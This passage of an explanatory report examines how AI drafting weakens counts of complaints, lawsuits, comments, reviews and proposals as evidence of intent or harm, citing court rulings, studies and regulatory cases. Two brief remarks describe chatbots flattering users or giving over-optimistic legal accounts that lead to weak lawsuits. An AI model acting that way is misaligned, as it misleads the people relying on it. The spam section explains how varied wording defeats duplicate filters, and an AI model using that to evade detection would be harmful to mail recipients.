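The reply is largely correct for money. If an AI agent helps a fraudster take $20,000 in an afternoon, the victims lose as much as if the fraud had taken a year of letters and phone calls. The amount is a fair measure of the loss but a poor measure of the fraudster's persistence. Even for money, the balance between harm and culpability is unsettled. *Sentencing Commission Plans To Reassess Fraud Guidelines* (Bishop, 2025) reported that the Commission would examine whether the fraud guidelines properly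 reflect both a defendant's culpability and the harm to victims.

The reply is also persuasive for images of actual children. The Supreme Court has described such images as a lasting record of abuse whose circulation adds to the child's injury. A collection of 4,000 files can involve many more victims than a collection of 40, even if the offender obtained it in one download. On this view, saturation does not prove that the table is wrong, because offences may have become more harmful, and that could justify longer recommended sentences for nearly everyone.

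But if the table is meant to reflect harm, it measures it badly. Someone with 600 images receives the same five levels as the offender in the 2019 data who had 2,999,033. Eight short videos of one child count for more than 500 photographs of 500 children. A duplicate on a second device involves no additional victim. Counting identifiable victims would measure harm better than counting files, although it would take investigators longer. For wholly generated images, the number of victims would be zero. The government has argued that these images cause other harms, such as helping offenders to groom children, but an offender can do that with one image, so the size of the collection is little indication of that harm.

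The Chinese count is a reasonable measure of harm when the viewers are people, because a false accusation damages a reputation more when 5,000 people have read it than when 50 have. The poster may not have expected so many readers, and whether people deserve extra punishment for results they did not expect is an old dispute in criminal law. Automated views do not raise that dispute, because they add nothing to the damage or to the poster's blame. A court that counts them punishes the poster for the work of whoever ran the program.

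## Repeated requests, complaints and lawsuits

Some laws take into account how often people exercise a right, such as the right to ask a company for a copy of their data, complain to a regulator or sue. A single request, complaint or lawsuit is usually harmless, but a person can use many of them to harass an opponent or tie up an office, which lawyers call abuse of a right. Officials have often inferred abuse from repetition, since few people would draft dozens of complaints without either a serious grievance or a wish to cause trouble. The number of complaints never showed which of these motivated the person, and AI agents have made it weaker evidence of either.

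### Seventy-seven complaints in Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to learn what data an organisation holds about them, and to complain to a national authority if the organisation does not comply. Both are normally free. But if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because of their repetitive character", the organisation (under Article 12(5)) or the authority (under Article 57(4)) may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act. It must then prove that the requests are unfounded or excessive.

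In February 2020 a man identified as F R complained to Austria's data protection authority that a company had not answered his access request within a month. The authority refused to act, noting that he had sent it 77 similar complaints against different organisations in about 20 months and had regularly telephoned to add to them. An Austrian court annulled the refusal because the authority had not pointed to any abusive conduct in its reasons. The authority appealed, and the appeal court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

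In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the CJEU ruled that requests are not excessive "solely on account of their number during a specific period". The data protection authority must also show an abusive intention. The court reasoned that someone whom many companies ignore may have to complain once for each refusal, so a high number may reflect the companies' failings. A fixed threshold could therefore deprive people of the right to complain when they most need it. The court said the number can still help prove abusive intention, for example when a person complains about many organisations with which they may have no connection and the content of the complaints also suggests a wish to paralyse the authority.

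This reasoning suits cases where AI agents send the requests and complaints. Suppose someone tells an agent to ask 300 companies what data they hold, and to complain about each one that misses the deadline. If a quarter of them miss it, the agent sends 75 complaints, almost as many as F R, and every one is justified. But an agent that picks the companies carelessly will also write to some that have never heard of its user. Those requests resemble the court's example of abuse, even though the user only wanted to be thorough.

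The court's answer to the authority's workload is less suited to complaints written by AI agents. It held that governments must give authorities enough resources to handle all complaints, and that an authority cannot refuse someone merely for taking up far more of its time than the average person does. That was manageable when the effort of writing limited the number of complaints. If agents remove that limit, a government could keep adding staff and still fall behind.

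According to Schönherr's *Austria* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, the Austrian Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling later that month to six cases, including F R's. It set aside all six lower-court decisions because the lower court had failed to investigate the complainants' motives, so F R had not yet won. It also held that an abusive intention does not require malice. Signs of an abusive intention include seeking publicity, acting out of hostility, and repeating a complaint that has already failed.

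In March 2025 a lower Austrian court added that a complaint may be abusive if handling it would put an unreasonable extra burden on the authority. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's position on resources. The burden grows with the number of complaints, so a test based on burden alone could again let that number decide cases. Schönherr also argues that complaining to change a whole industry's practice is an improper motive. But the CJEU valued complaints partly because they alert authorities to infringements, and a campaigner's complaint can do that as well as anyone else's.

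### When a first request is abusive

In the next case, a man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and 13 days later made a single request for the data it held about him. The optician refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters that said he systematically subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

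On 19 March 2026, the CJEU ruled in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* that even a first request to a company can be excessive. The company must show that the person made the request with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating grounds for compensation, rather than to check how the company was using the data. Public information that the person has made many requests to other organisations, followed by compensation claims, may help to prove this. The Austrian authority had treated a high number of requests as enough to justify refusal. After the two rulings, a high number is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove abuse, but it can support other evidence.

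The CJEU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), lists some of that other evidence: whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. The German court must apply these criteria to the optician's case.

An invented example shows how a count can support other evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who request their data only want compensation, and that 50% of them have sent at least 50 requests, compared with 5% of other requesters. Knowing that someone has sent at least 50 requests then raises the probability that they only want compensation from 1% to 9%. Suppose also that 80% of the compensation seekers, but only 1% of the others, gave a company their data without needing to and requested it back within two weeks. If the two facts are independent within each group, together they raise the probability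 to 89%. Once AI agents become common and half of the other requesters have also sent at least 50 requests, the count adds nothing and the probability falls to 45%. The company then needs other evidence, such as the requester's history of claims.

A history of compensation claims is better evidence of intent than the number of requests because an honest person has little reason to create one. An agent that requests data from 200 companies for a cautious user produces no compensation claims unless companies break the law. However, ten blog articles about a person's history of claims count as a single piece of evidence if they all repeat one lawyer's newsletter.

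The court also limited compensation for such claims. A claimant must prove actual damage and cannot recover if their own conduct was its main cause. These limits may discourage mass claims more than the right to refuse does, because they make each claim worth less and don't require anyone to count them.

### The proposal to lower the burden of proof

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal, as quoted in a legal commentary on Mondaq, would add an exception to Article 12(5) of the GDPR for people who abuse their rights under the regulation "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A recital, an explanatory passage in the draft, would lower the burden of proof on organisations to a "reasonable" standard. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Commission argued that abusive conduct lies outside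 the organisation's influence.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the lower burden and said organisations should have to demonstrate an "abusive intention" (McCann FitzGerald, *Blocking Bad-Faith DSARs*). A month later the CJEU took the same view of the existing law in *Brillen Rottler*. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) also criticised the proposal for letting organisations refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming they are abusive.

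The burden of proof matters more as requests become easier to send. A company that only has to show reasonable grounds might rely on little more than a large number of requests. The reference to other purposes also puts honest users at risk. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) points out that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A driver who wants trip records for a wage claim has a purpose unrelated to data protection, but is not abusing the right of access. The CJEU has held, in a case about a patient's medical records, that such a purpose does not by itself defeat a request.

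The change is not yet law. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. EU leaders had asked for an agreement before the end of the year.

### Rules that count failures

Other laws combine number and intent differently. Some count only the requests or lawsuits that failed.

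| Rule | What it counts | What else matters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Manifestly unfounded notices and complaints to an online platform | Their share of the person's total, how serious the misuse is, and intention where the platform can identify it | After a warning, the platform stops processing the person's notices and complaints for a time |
| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 14 | No fixed number | Burden, motive, the value of the request, and harassment or distress to staff | The public body may refuse a vexatious request |
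| California's vexatious-litigant statute | Five lawsuits lost within seven years by a person acting without a lawyer | Other routes to the same label, such as suing again over a decided case | The person may have to provide security for costs or get a judge's permission to sue |
| US three-strikes rule for prisoners | Three federal cases or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or failing to state a valid claim | An exception for imminent danger of serious physical injury | The prisoner must pay the full filing fee in advance |

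Article 23 requires platforms to consider the proportion of a person's notices that are unfounded, as well as the number. If two people each send 200 unfounded notices and one of them also sends 9,800 sound ones, a raw count would treat them alike, even though the first person's rate is 100% and the second's is 2%. But someone can cheaply lower their rate by having an AI agent find thousands of obvious violations and report them correctly, so platforms still need the other two factors.

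The British rule comes closest to the CJEU's approach. In *Dransfield* (2012), a tribunal gave weight to the number of a person's earlier requests but held that volume alone might not be decisive, particularly if the public body had handled the earlier ones badly. A separate British rule limits workload regardless of motive. A central government department may refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, at a notional £25 an hour. It may add together similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from one person, or from people who appear to be acting together. This makes splitting a request among friends less useful, but it could also affect strangers, because 20 people who ask the same AI assistant for help may send almost identical letters without knowing of one another.

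California's statute and the three-strikes rule are harder to distort with generated text because each counted item requires a court's decision. Cases a person wins never count, however many they file, and drafting five complaints does not give them five losses. To inflate someone's count, an enemy would have to file lawsuits in that person's name and lose them.

But counting losses is slow. Someone who files a hundred lawsuits in a week has no losses until judges start to rule, although California also counts a case that the person unjustifiably leaves pending for two years without a trial or hearing. Counting losses also leaves out what happens within a case. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a Minnesota man who sued after his divorce. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later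 he returned with a typed one, prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. That is only two lost cases, and California requires five, though its statute has a separate provision for people who repeatedly file baseless papers.

Losing a lawsuit is also weak evidence of bad faith. In *Lomax v. Ortiz-Marquez* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a dismissal for failing to state a valid claim counts as a strike even if the prisoner is free to refile it. A prisoner who sincerely believes an AI model's optimistic account of the law could get three strikes.

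### More lawsuits without lawyers

The best evidence of how AI drafting has affected lawsuits comes from American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year. They left out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, and matched the rest to 46 million docket entries, the court's records of each filing, order and hearing. They looked only at the first 180 days of each case, because many recent cases had not had time to finish.

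| Cases with a self-represented party | Before widespread AI use | Latest figure or later average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all civil cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost by the self-represented party | 19% | 13% |

The two filing figures in the last column are for fiscal year 2025, the docket figure is for the second quarter of 2025, and the outcomes are averages since late 2022. The outcomes cover only cases that ended within 180 days, and self-represented parties won fewer than 1% of those.

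Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants. It was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was nearly absent from fields such as patents. All but six states exceeded their highest count from any year before AI tools became common. Drafting becoming easier explains this pattern better than a local change in policy does. But everyone gained access to the tools at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the growth.

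They also ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which suggests few false alarms on this material, although the reliability of such detectors is disputed. It flagged 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the 2026 figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The sample also includes complaints written by lawyers and underrepresents people without lawyers, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the additional self-represented plaintiffs used AI.

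Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and miscellaneous federal statute cases. The study scored each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how many words typical of AI writing it contained. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. These high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in other recent ones. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the others. The plaintiffs' win rates did not differ significantly.

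The two studies' findings about quality are compatible, even though Shah and Levy found that outcomes had hardly changed. If about one complaint in seven is 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which would be hard to notice among normal fluctuations. Both studies also depend on cases that have already ended, and many recent ones are still open.

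### Access to justice and overload

These figures may show people using a right they previously could not afford to use. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, has written that AI offers "great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who cannot pay for a lawyer. Settlements reached within 180 days more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and many of those plaintiffs presumably received something. Some defendants settle only to get rid of a weak case, but settlements' share of outcomes did not fall as the number of cases grew. One might have expected it to fall if most of the new cases were worthless.

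However, Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the new plaintiffs do not appear to be mainly the poorest. The study found clear evidence of access to drafting, but not of access to a remedy. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may also persuade them to bring cases a lawyer would have advised against.

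The other reading is that courts are being overwhelmed, although cases are not taking longer to resolve so far. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court than before, because there were more cases and more activity in each. Judge Patrick Schiltz, who dismissed the Minnesota man's second lawsuit and ordered any future filings from him shredded, called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990.

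A surge in lawsuits may reveal little about the plaintiffs' intentions. The court in Vermont went from about 45 self-represented cases a year to over 1,100, nearly all of them asking it to make the immigration service decide a delayed application. The increase apparently came from online advice to draft the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and file it in Vermont, where the court had a reputation for speed. The plaintiffs each wanted a decision on their own application, though a thousand similar petitions might look to the court like a campaign by one organisation.

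Rules against vexatious litigants can do little about this kind of growth because they are based on the number of cases per person. A limit of five lost cases, for example, does not affect someone who files once. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the complaints with high AI scores came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. Shah and Levy's preliminary analysis of surnames suggests that existing litigants are filing more often but account for much less of the growth than new ones.

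The same limit could be too strict for a sincere person who files several times. In the recent cases that Shah and Levy studied, judges dismissed 63% and the self-represented party lost another 13%. If all of a litigant's cases had those odds, six or seven would produce five failures on average. Not every dismissal counts as a loss under California's statute, so the true number is probably higher. Still, when most cases fail, a count of failures partly measures how many cases a person has filed, and AI has made filing easier. The reasons judges give are better evidence of bad faith, because they can show that a plaintiff sued again over a point a court had already decided. That plaintiff has at least had a warning, whereas one who loses five unrelated cases may just have had poor advice.

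## Comments, reviews and applications read as sincere interest

Officials may hold a large number of complaints or lawsuits against the person who sends them, but people often take a large number of comments or reviews as sincere. A regulator who receives thousands of comments against a proposed rule may conclude that the public dislikes it. A shopper may trust a product with 2,000 good reviews because so many customers seem to have bought it. Both assume that each comment or review came from a person who cared enough to write it. Employers make the same assumption when they take a single carefully tailored application as a sign that the applicant wants the job and would do it well.

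### What a tailored application used to show

The best measurement of such a signal losing its value comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications sent for them between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button, using the job description and the freelancer's profile. The researchers could see who used the tool, although employers cannot.

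The study measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening a job post and applying for it. It measured tailoring by having a language model mark each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal, and four concerned general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. Marks for the job-specific questions counted double, but dropped to zero if more than 96% of the text matched another proposal from the same freelancer. The final score ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample that people also marked, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

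| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent on an application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped a freelancer as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

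The later number of applications covers the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and the other later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal scored about 0.4 points higher when the freelancer spent twice as long as usual on it. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took twice as long scored about 0.2 points lower. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 and outscored the earlier ones even when the freelancer had spent almost no time on them. Galdin and Silbert do not establish why these proposals scored lower when freelancers spent longer on them, but perhaps freelancers who edited the tool's draft cut some of the job-specific sentences that earned points. Later proposals written without the tool still tended to score higher when freelancers spent more time on them, but the link was weaker than before. Some of those proposals were probably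 written with ChatGPT, but the researchers could not detect this.

Employers soon gave less weight to tailored proposals. Three extra points for tailoring used to raise a freelancer's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%, but by 2024 they raised it by only about 10%. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer use that difference to identify careful freelancers. Those freelancers were still the better choice, because time spent on a proposal predicted a five-star result almost as well as it had before ChatGPT.

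The researchers could observe results only for freelancers who were hired, and the later sample has only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one. A weak link between tailoring and results may therefore remain, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the one in the earlier sample.

To estimate who loses when the signal disappears, Galdin and Silbert built a model on Spence's theory, in which more able freelancers find it easier to put effort into an application. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers hire from the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and from the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. More able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when they can compete only on price. Their reputation on the website helps little,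 because reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers lose almost nothing, since lower wages make up for the weaker hires.

The simulation removes the signal completely, but real employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. It also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making weak programmers more productive. The 19% figure is therefore an estimate of how much one mechanism could change who gets hired, and the actual change may be smaller.

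### Journals and the reward for polish

An employer with a $100 job has little to go on except the proposal. An academic journal has reviewers who read the work itself, so it might continue to reward good research even when good prose costs almost nothing. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, examine this possibility with a mathematical model. Authors in the model divide their effort between substance, meaning what a paper establishes, and presentation. The chance that the journal endorses a paper is:

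chance of endorsement = e × (π₀ + sₓ·x + s_y·y)

Here x is the effort an author puts into substance and y the effort put into presentation. The weights sₓ and s_y are how strongly reviewers reward each, e is how much expert assessment the journal provides, and π₀ is a starting level. Bichler and Gopal compare the journal with a platform that runs the same automated checks for errors but does not judge a paper's importance. Authors do more substantive work for the journal than for the platform only if the reward for presentation, relative to the reward for substance, is below a threshold. That threshold falls as presentation becomes easier to produce, if competition for authors' time and other resources stays the same.

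For example, suppose an extra hour of research adds 2 percentage points to an author's chance of acceptance, and an hour of polishing adds 1. The author will spend the hour on research. If AI lets the author do five hours' worth of polishing in one hour, polishing adds 5 points and becomes the better use of the time, even though the reviewers' standards haven't changed. If reviewers give polish no weight, the author will still choose research. Faster writing therefore reduces substantive effort only when reviewers reward the writing enough.

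Reviewers may not correct this by themselves. If strong researchers also tend to present their work well, polish helps predict quality, and a reviewer who wants to predict accurately will keep rewarding it. In the model, the weight on polish that gives the best prediction can even rise as polish becomes easier to produce. A journal may then do better by committing to ignore presentation, even though it will select papers a little less accurately. If a journal endorses too many worthless papers, readers stop trusting its endorsement, good authors stop seeking it, and its credibility can collapse suddenly.

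Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after ChatGPT's release. The model also suggests that journals should not infer much from the number of papers they receive, because a review policy that attracts fewer genuine submissions can still lead to more substantive work in total.

These theoretical results assume that AI does not reduce the effort scientific judgement takes, and that reviewers can recognise substance, which may be difficult from the text alone. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so their flags were almost no evidence of a flaw.

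### Comments on proposed rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to consider the relevant material that people submit in public comments and to explain the basis of their final rules. Courts also expect agencies to answer significant objections. Agencies do not have to count comments as votes, so ten thousand copies of a weak argument should carry no more weight than one. A single letter that identifies a serious error, however, may force an agency to change its plan.

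The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, had to weigh comments in this way when it wrote a rule against fake reviews. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), an advertising association with more than 700 member companies disputed the agency's estimate of what the rule would cost businesses. The association cited two surveys, which 18 and 19 unnamed members had answered. Despite the association's size, the FTC gave the surveys little weight because nothing showed that those members were representative, and the few who estimated their costs did not explain the figures.

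In practice, large numbers of comments still attract attention, and people were faking them before generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that a campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and that one student who supported it generated 7 million with a script. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Repetition does not prove fraud, because real people often sign form letters. But it made this manipulation easy to detect, and a language model could have avoided it by wording all 15 million generated comments differently.

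In a more recent British case, fake responses would have hidden majority support for a policy if they had been counted. In October 2023 the government consulted the public on plans to restrict disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of those responses. The health department had identified 76% of them as fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed the restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If every fraudulent response was opposed, support across all responses would have been only about 19%. The press blamed AI, but the fraudulent responses mainly answered multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can do without AI.

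### Southern California's 20,000 emails

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick has a lobbying firm whose clients include the local gas company's owner.

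Despite its headline, the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it for these emails. He had said earlier that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them would have had to respond, which is possible for a well-run campaign.

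There is better evidence that some emails did not come from the people named on them. Several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had drafted. The agency contacted 172 of the named senders and received five replies, in which two people confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about theirs. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. The agency drew no conclusion about the other emails.

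Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but it is unclear whether they decided it. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. In March 2026, state and local officials, 22 in all, asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and another one, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

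In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails that opposed air-quality rules, in a campaign run by another firm that advertises AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes apparently fake comments against renewable energy. None of these reports establishes that AI wrote the messages, and it may not matter much whether it did, since a resident who asks a chatbot to write an objection she agrees with is still sincere. These comments are misleading because the people named on them did not send them.

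A sincere person can also distort a count. Planning Magazine mentions a British AI service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. If it sends one person's objection to 50 projects, each planning office receives an objection from a real resident, but the 50 objections are evidence of only one person's opinion about housing, and little evidence that the person has looked at any of the plans.

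### Whether legislators can tell

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner of Cornell University tested whether elected officials would notice that AI had written some of the mail they received. They asked students to write letters from left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write similar ones. They then used a program to send 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They published the full results in the journal *New Media & Society* in 2023.

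Legislators replied to 17.3% of the emails written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's emails got slightly more replies on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was never more than about 4 percentage points.

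The researchers assumed that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message. But a reply is only a rough sign that the legislator was convinced, because some offices answer nearly everything as a courtesy and others answer almost nothing. The experiment also tested messages one or a few at a time, so it shows that an AI-written email could pass as a constituent's, but not that a thousand of them would change a vote.

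Some legislators told the researchers how they spot fakes. One noticed an email from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father, and others looked for details about the district or recognised their constituents' names. Current models rarely make mistakes like the one in the Johnson email, and anyone running a campaign can now supply a model with local news and street names. Recognising names may still work in a very small district. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail. Pollsters choose whom to ask, so a campaign cannot change a poll's result by sending more messages.

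### Reviews and the case against Rytr

Product reviews are more closely tied to individual experience than comments are, since an honest reviewer must have bought or used the product. The FTC's rule, which took effect in October 2024, is based on that connection. It bans reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, the buying and selling of such reviews, and the sale of fake followers and views. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the rule has no requirements specific to AI but applies to AI-generated reviews.

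The number of reviews can affect the penalty, though nothing in the rule makes a large number suspicious. The FTC can seek penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule, up to $51,744 per violation according to another law firm, FBT Gibbons. If each fake review counts as a violation, a seller who knowingly bought 100 of them could owe more than $5 million.

A few weeks before the rule took effect, the FTC brought a case that relied much more on numbers. Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 functions, one of which generated reviews. A user could enter "this product" and "dog shampoo" and receive a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, including 114 with more than 1,000 and 24 with more than 10,000. One had generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and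 moving services. Another had generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, an average of almost one a minute. On Rytr's unlimited plan, at $29 a month, each of those would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The FTC concluded that the "likely only use" of Rytr's review function was to help subscribers post fake reviews. It accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC finalized an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews.

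Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that generating a draft does not deceive anyone. A customer could use the tool to start an honest review and correct its errors, and the complaint did not identify any review that anyone had published. He wrote that under the FTC's reasoning, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable. In his view, a company that sells a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive.

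Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, questioned what could be inferred from the number of reviews subscribers generated. The complaint did not state how long most subscribers took to generate their reviews, so 100 might be the total over several years. Rytr also offered up to three versions of each review to compare, which suggests that it expected users to choose and edit.

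The FTC defended its case in a letter to a member of the public, writing that Rytr's tool was designed to produce thousands of detailed reviews from almost no input, and that these would be fake if anyone posted them. But in December 2025 it reopened the case and cancelled the order. Largely adopting the dissenters' arguments, the FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that records of subscribers generating thousands of reviews did not show that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using them to deceive, or even that anyone had published them. It also found that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to instructions in a White House plan.

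The vote was 2–0, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2025). Ferguson was chairman by then, and only one other commissioner took part. The reversal reflects a differently composed FTC's view of the evidence, but it does not settle the law because no court ruled on either version of the argument.

The dissenters' objection is strong for the 630 subscribers with more than 100 reviews. Someone who asks for three versions each time passes 100 after 34 requests, and a few rounds of rewording for each of several products would be enough. The objection is much weaker for the subscriber with 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches. Nobody can use that many products in a month, so the number of honest reviews one person can write is limited, just as the amount of heroin one person can use is limited. Even Holyoak conceded that some of the complaint's examples seemed "likely to have been fake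 if used". The number is good evidence of that subscriber's intent, even though reviews had become almost free to generate.

The number of reviews generated is weaker evidence against Rytr. The company's records contained the totals, but the complaint did not allege that anyone there had looked at them or knew what subscribers did with the text. The number also doesn't show how many shoppers saw a fake review. The subscriber would have needed accounts on websites that accept reviews to post all 39,200, and may have posted only a few or none. Investigators could have searched shopping websites for the generated text. A match would have shown that someone published the review, and might have led to the seller who benefited from it.

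## Spam filters that look for bulk

Rytr's records showed how many reviews each subscriber had generated. A mail provider has no such records for the strangers who write to its users, so it has to estimate a campaign's size from the messages that arrive. Size is useful evidence because most spam makes money only if it reaches thousands of people, whereas a personal letter usually goes to one. But several standard ways of measuring size depend on the messages having similar wording.

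### Copies and near-copies

The simplest method is to count identical messages. When an email arrives, the receiving server computes a checksum, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. The server sends the checksum to a shared database, which returns the number of times other servers have reported it. If a spammer spreads 10,000 copies across 500 companies, each company may receive only 20, but the shared count can reach 10,000. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses is a long-running service of this kind. A high count shows only that a message is bulk mail, so administrators also need a list of the newsletters their users have asked for.

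Under a strict checksum, changing one word makes a message look new. Near-duplicate detection allows for small changes by measuring how much two texts overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets combined. The items can be single words or short sequences of words. Here are three invented messages:

- A: Your parcel is waiting. Pay the delivery fee today.
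- B: Your parcel is waiting. Pay the delivery fee now.
- C: We are holding your package until you pay the shipping charge.

Ignoring punctuation, A and B each contain eight two-word sequences. They share seven of the nine distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. Message C contains ten sequences and shares only "pay the" with A, so their similarity is 1/17, or 0.06, although both messages ask for the same thing. Comparing single words gives 0.80 for A and B and 0.18 for A and C. A filter that groups messages with a similarity of at least 0.60 would treat A and B as one campaign and C as unrelated.

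Comparing every pair among a million messages would take about 500 billion comparisons. The MinHash technique avoids this. A program assigns a pseudo-random number to every word sequence in a message and keeps the smallest. The chance that two messages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 100 different numberings, and the share of matches estimates the similarity. It can then compare only the messages that match on several numbers.

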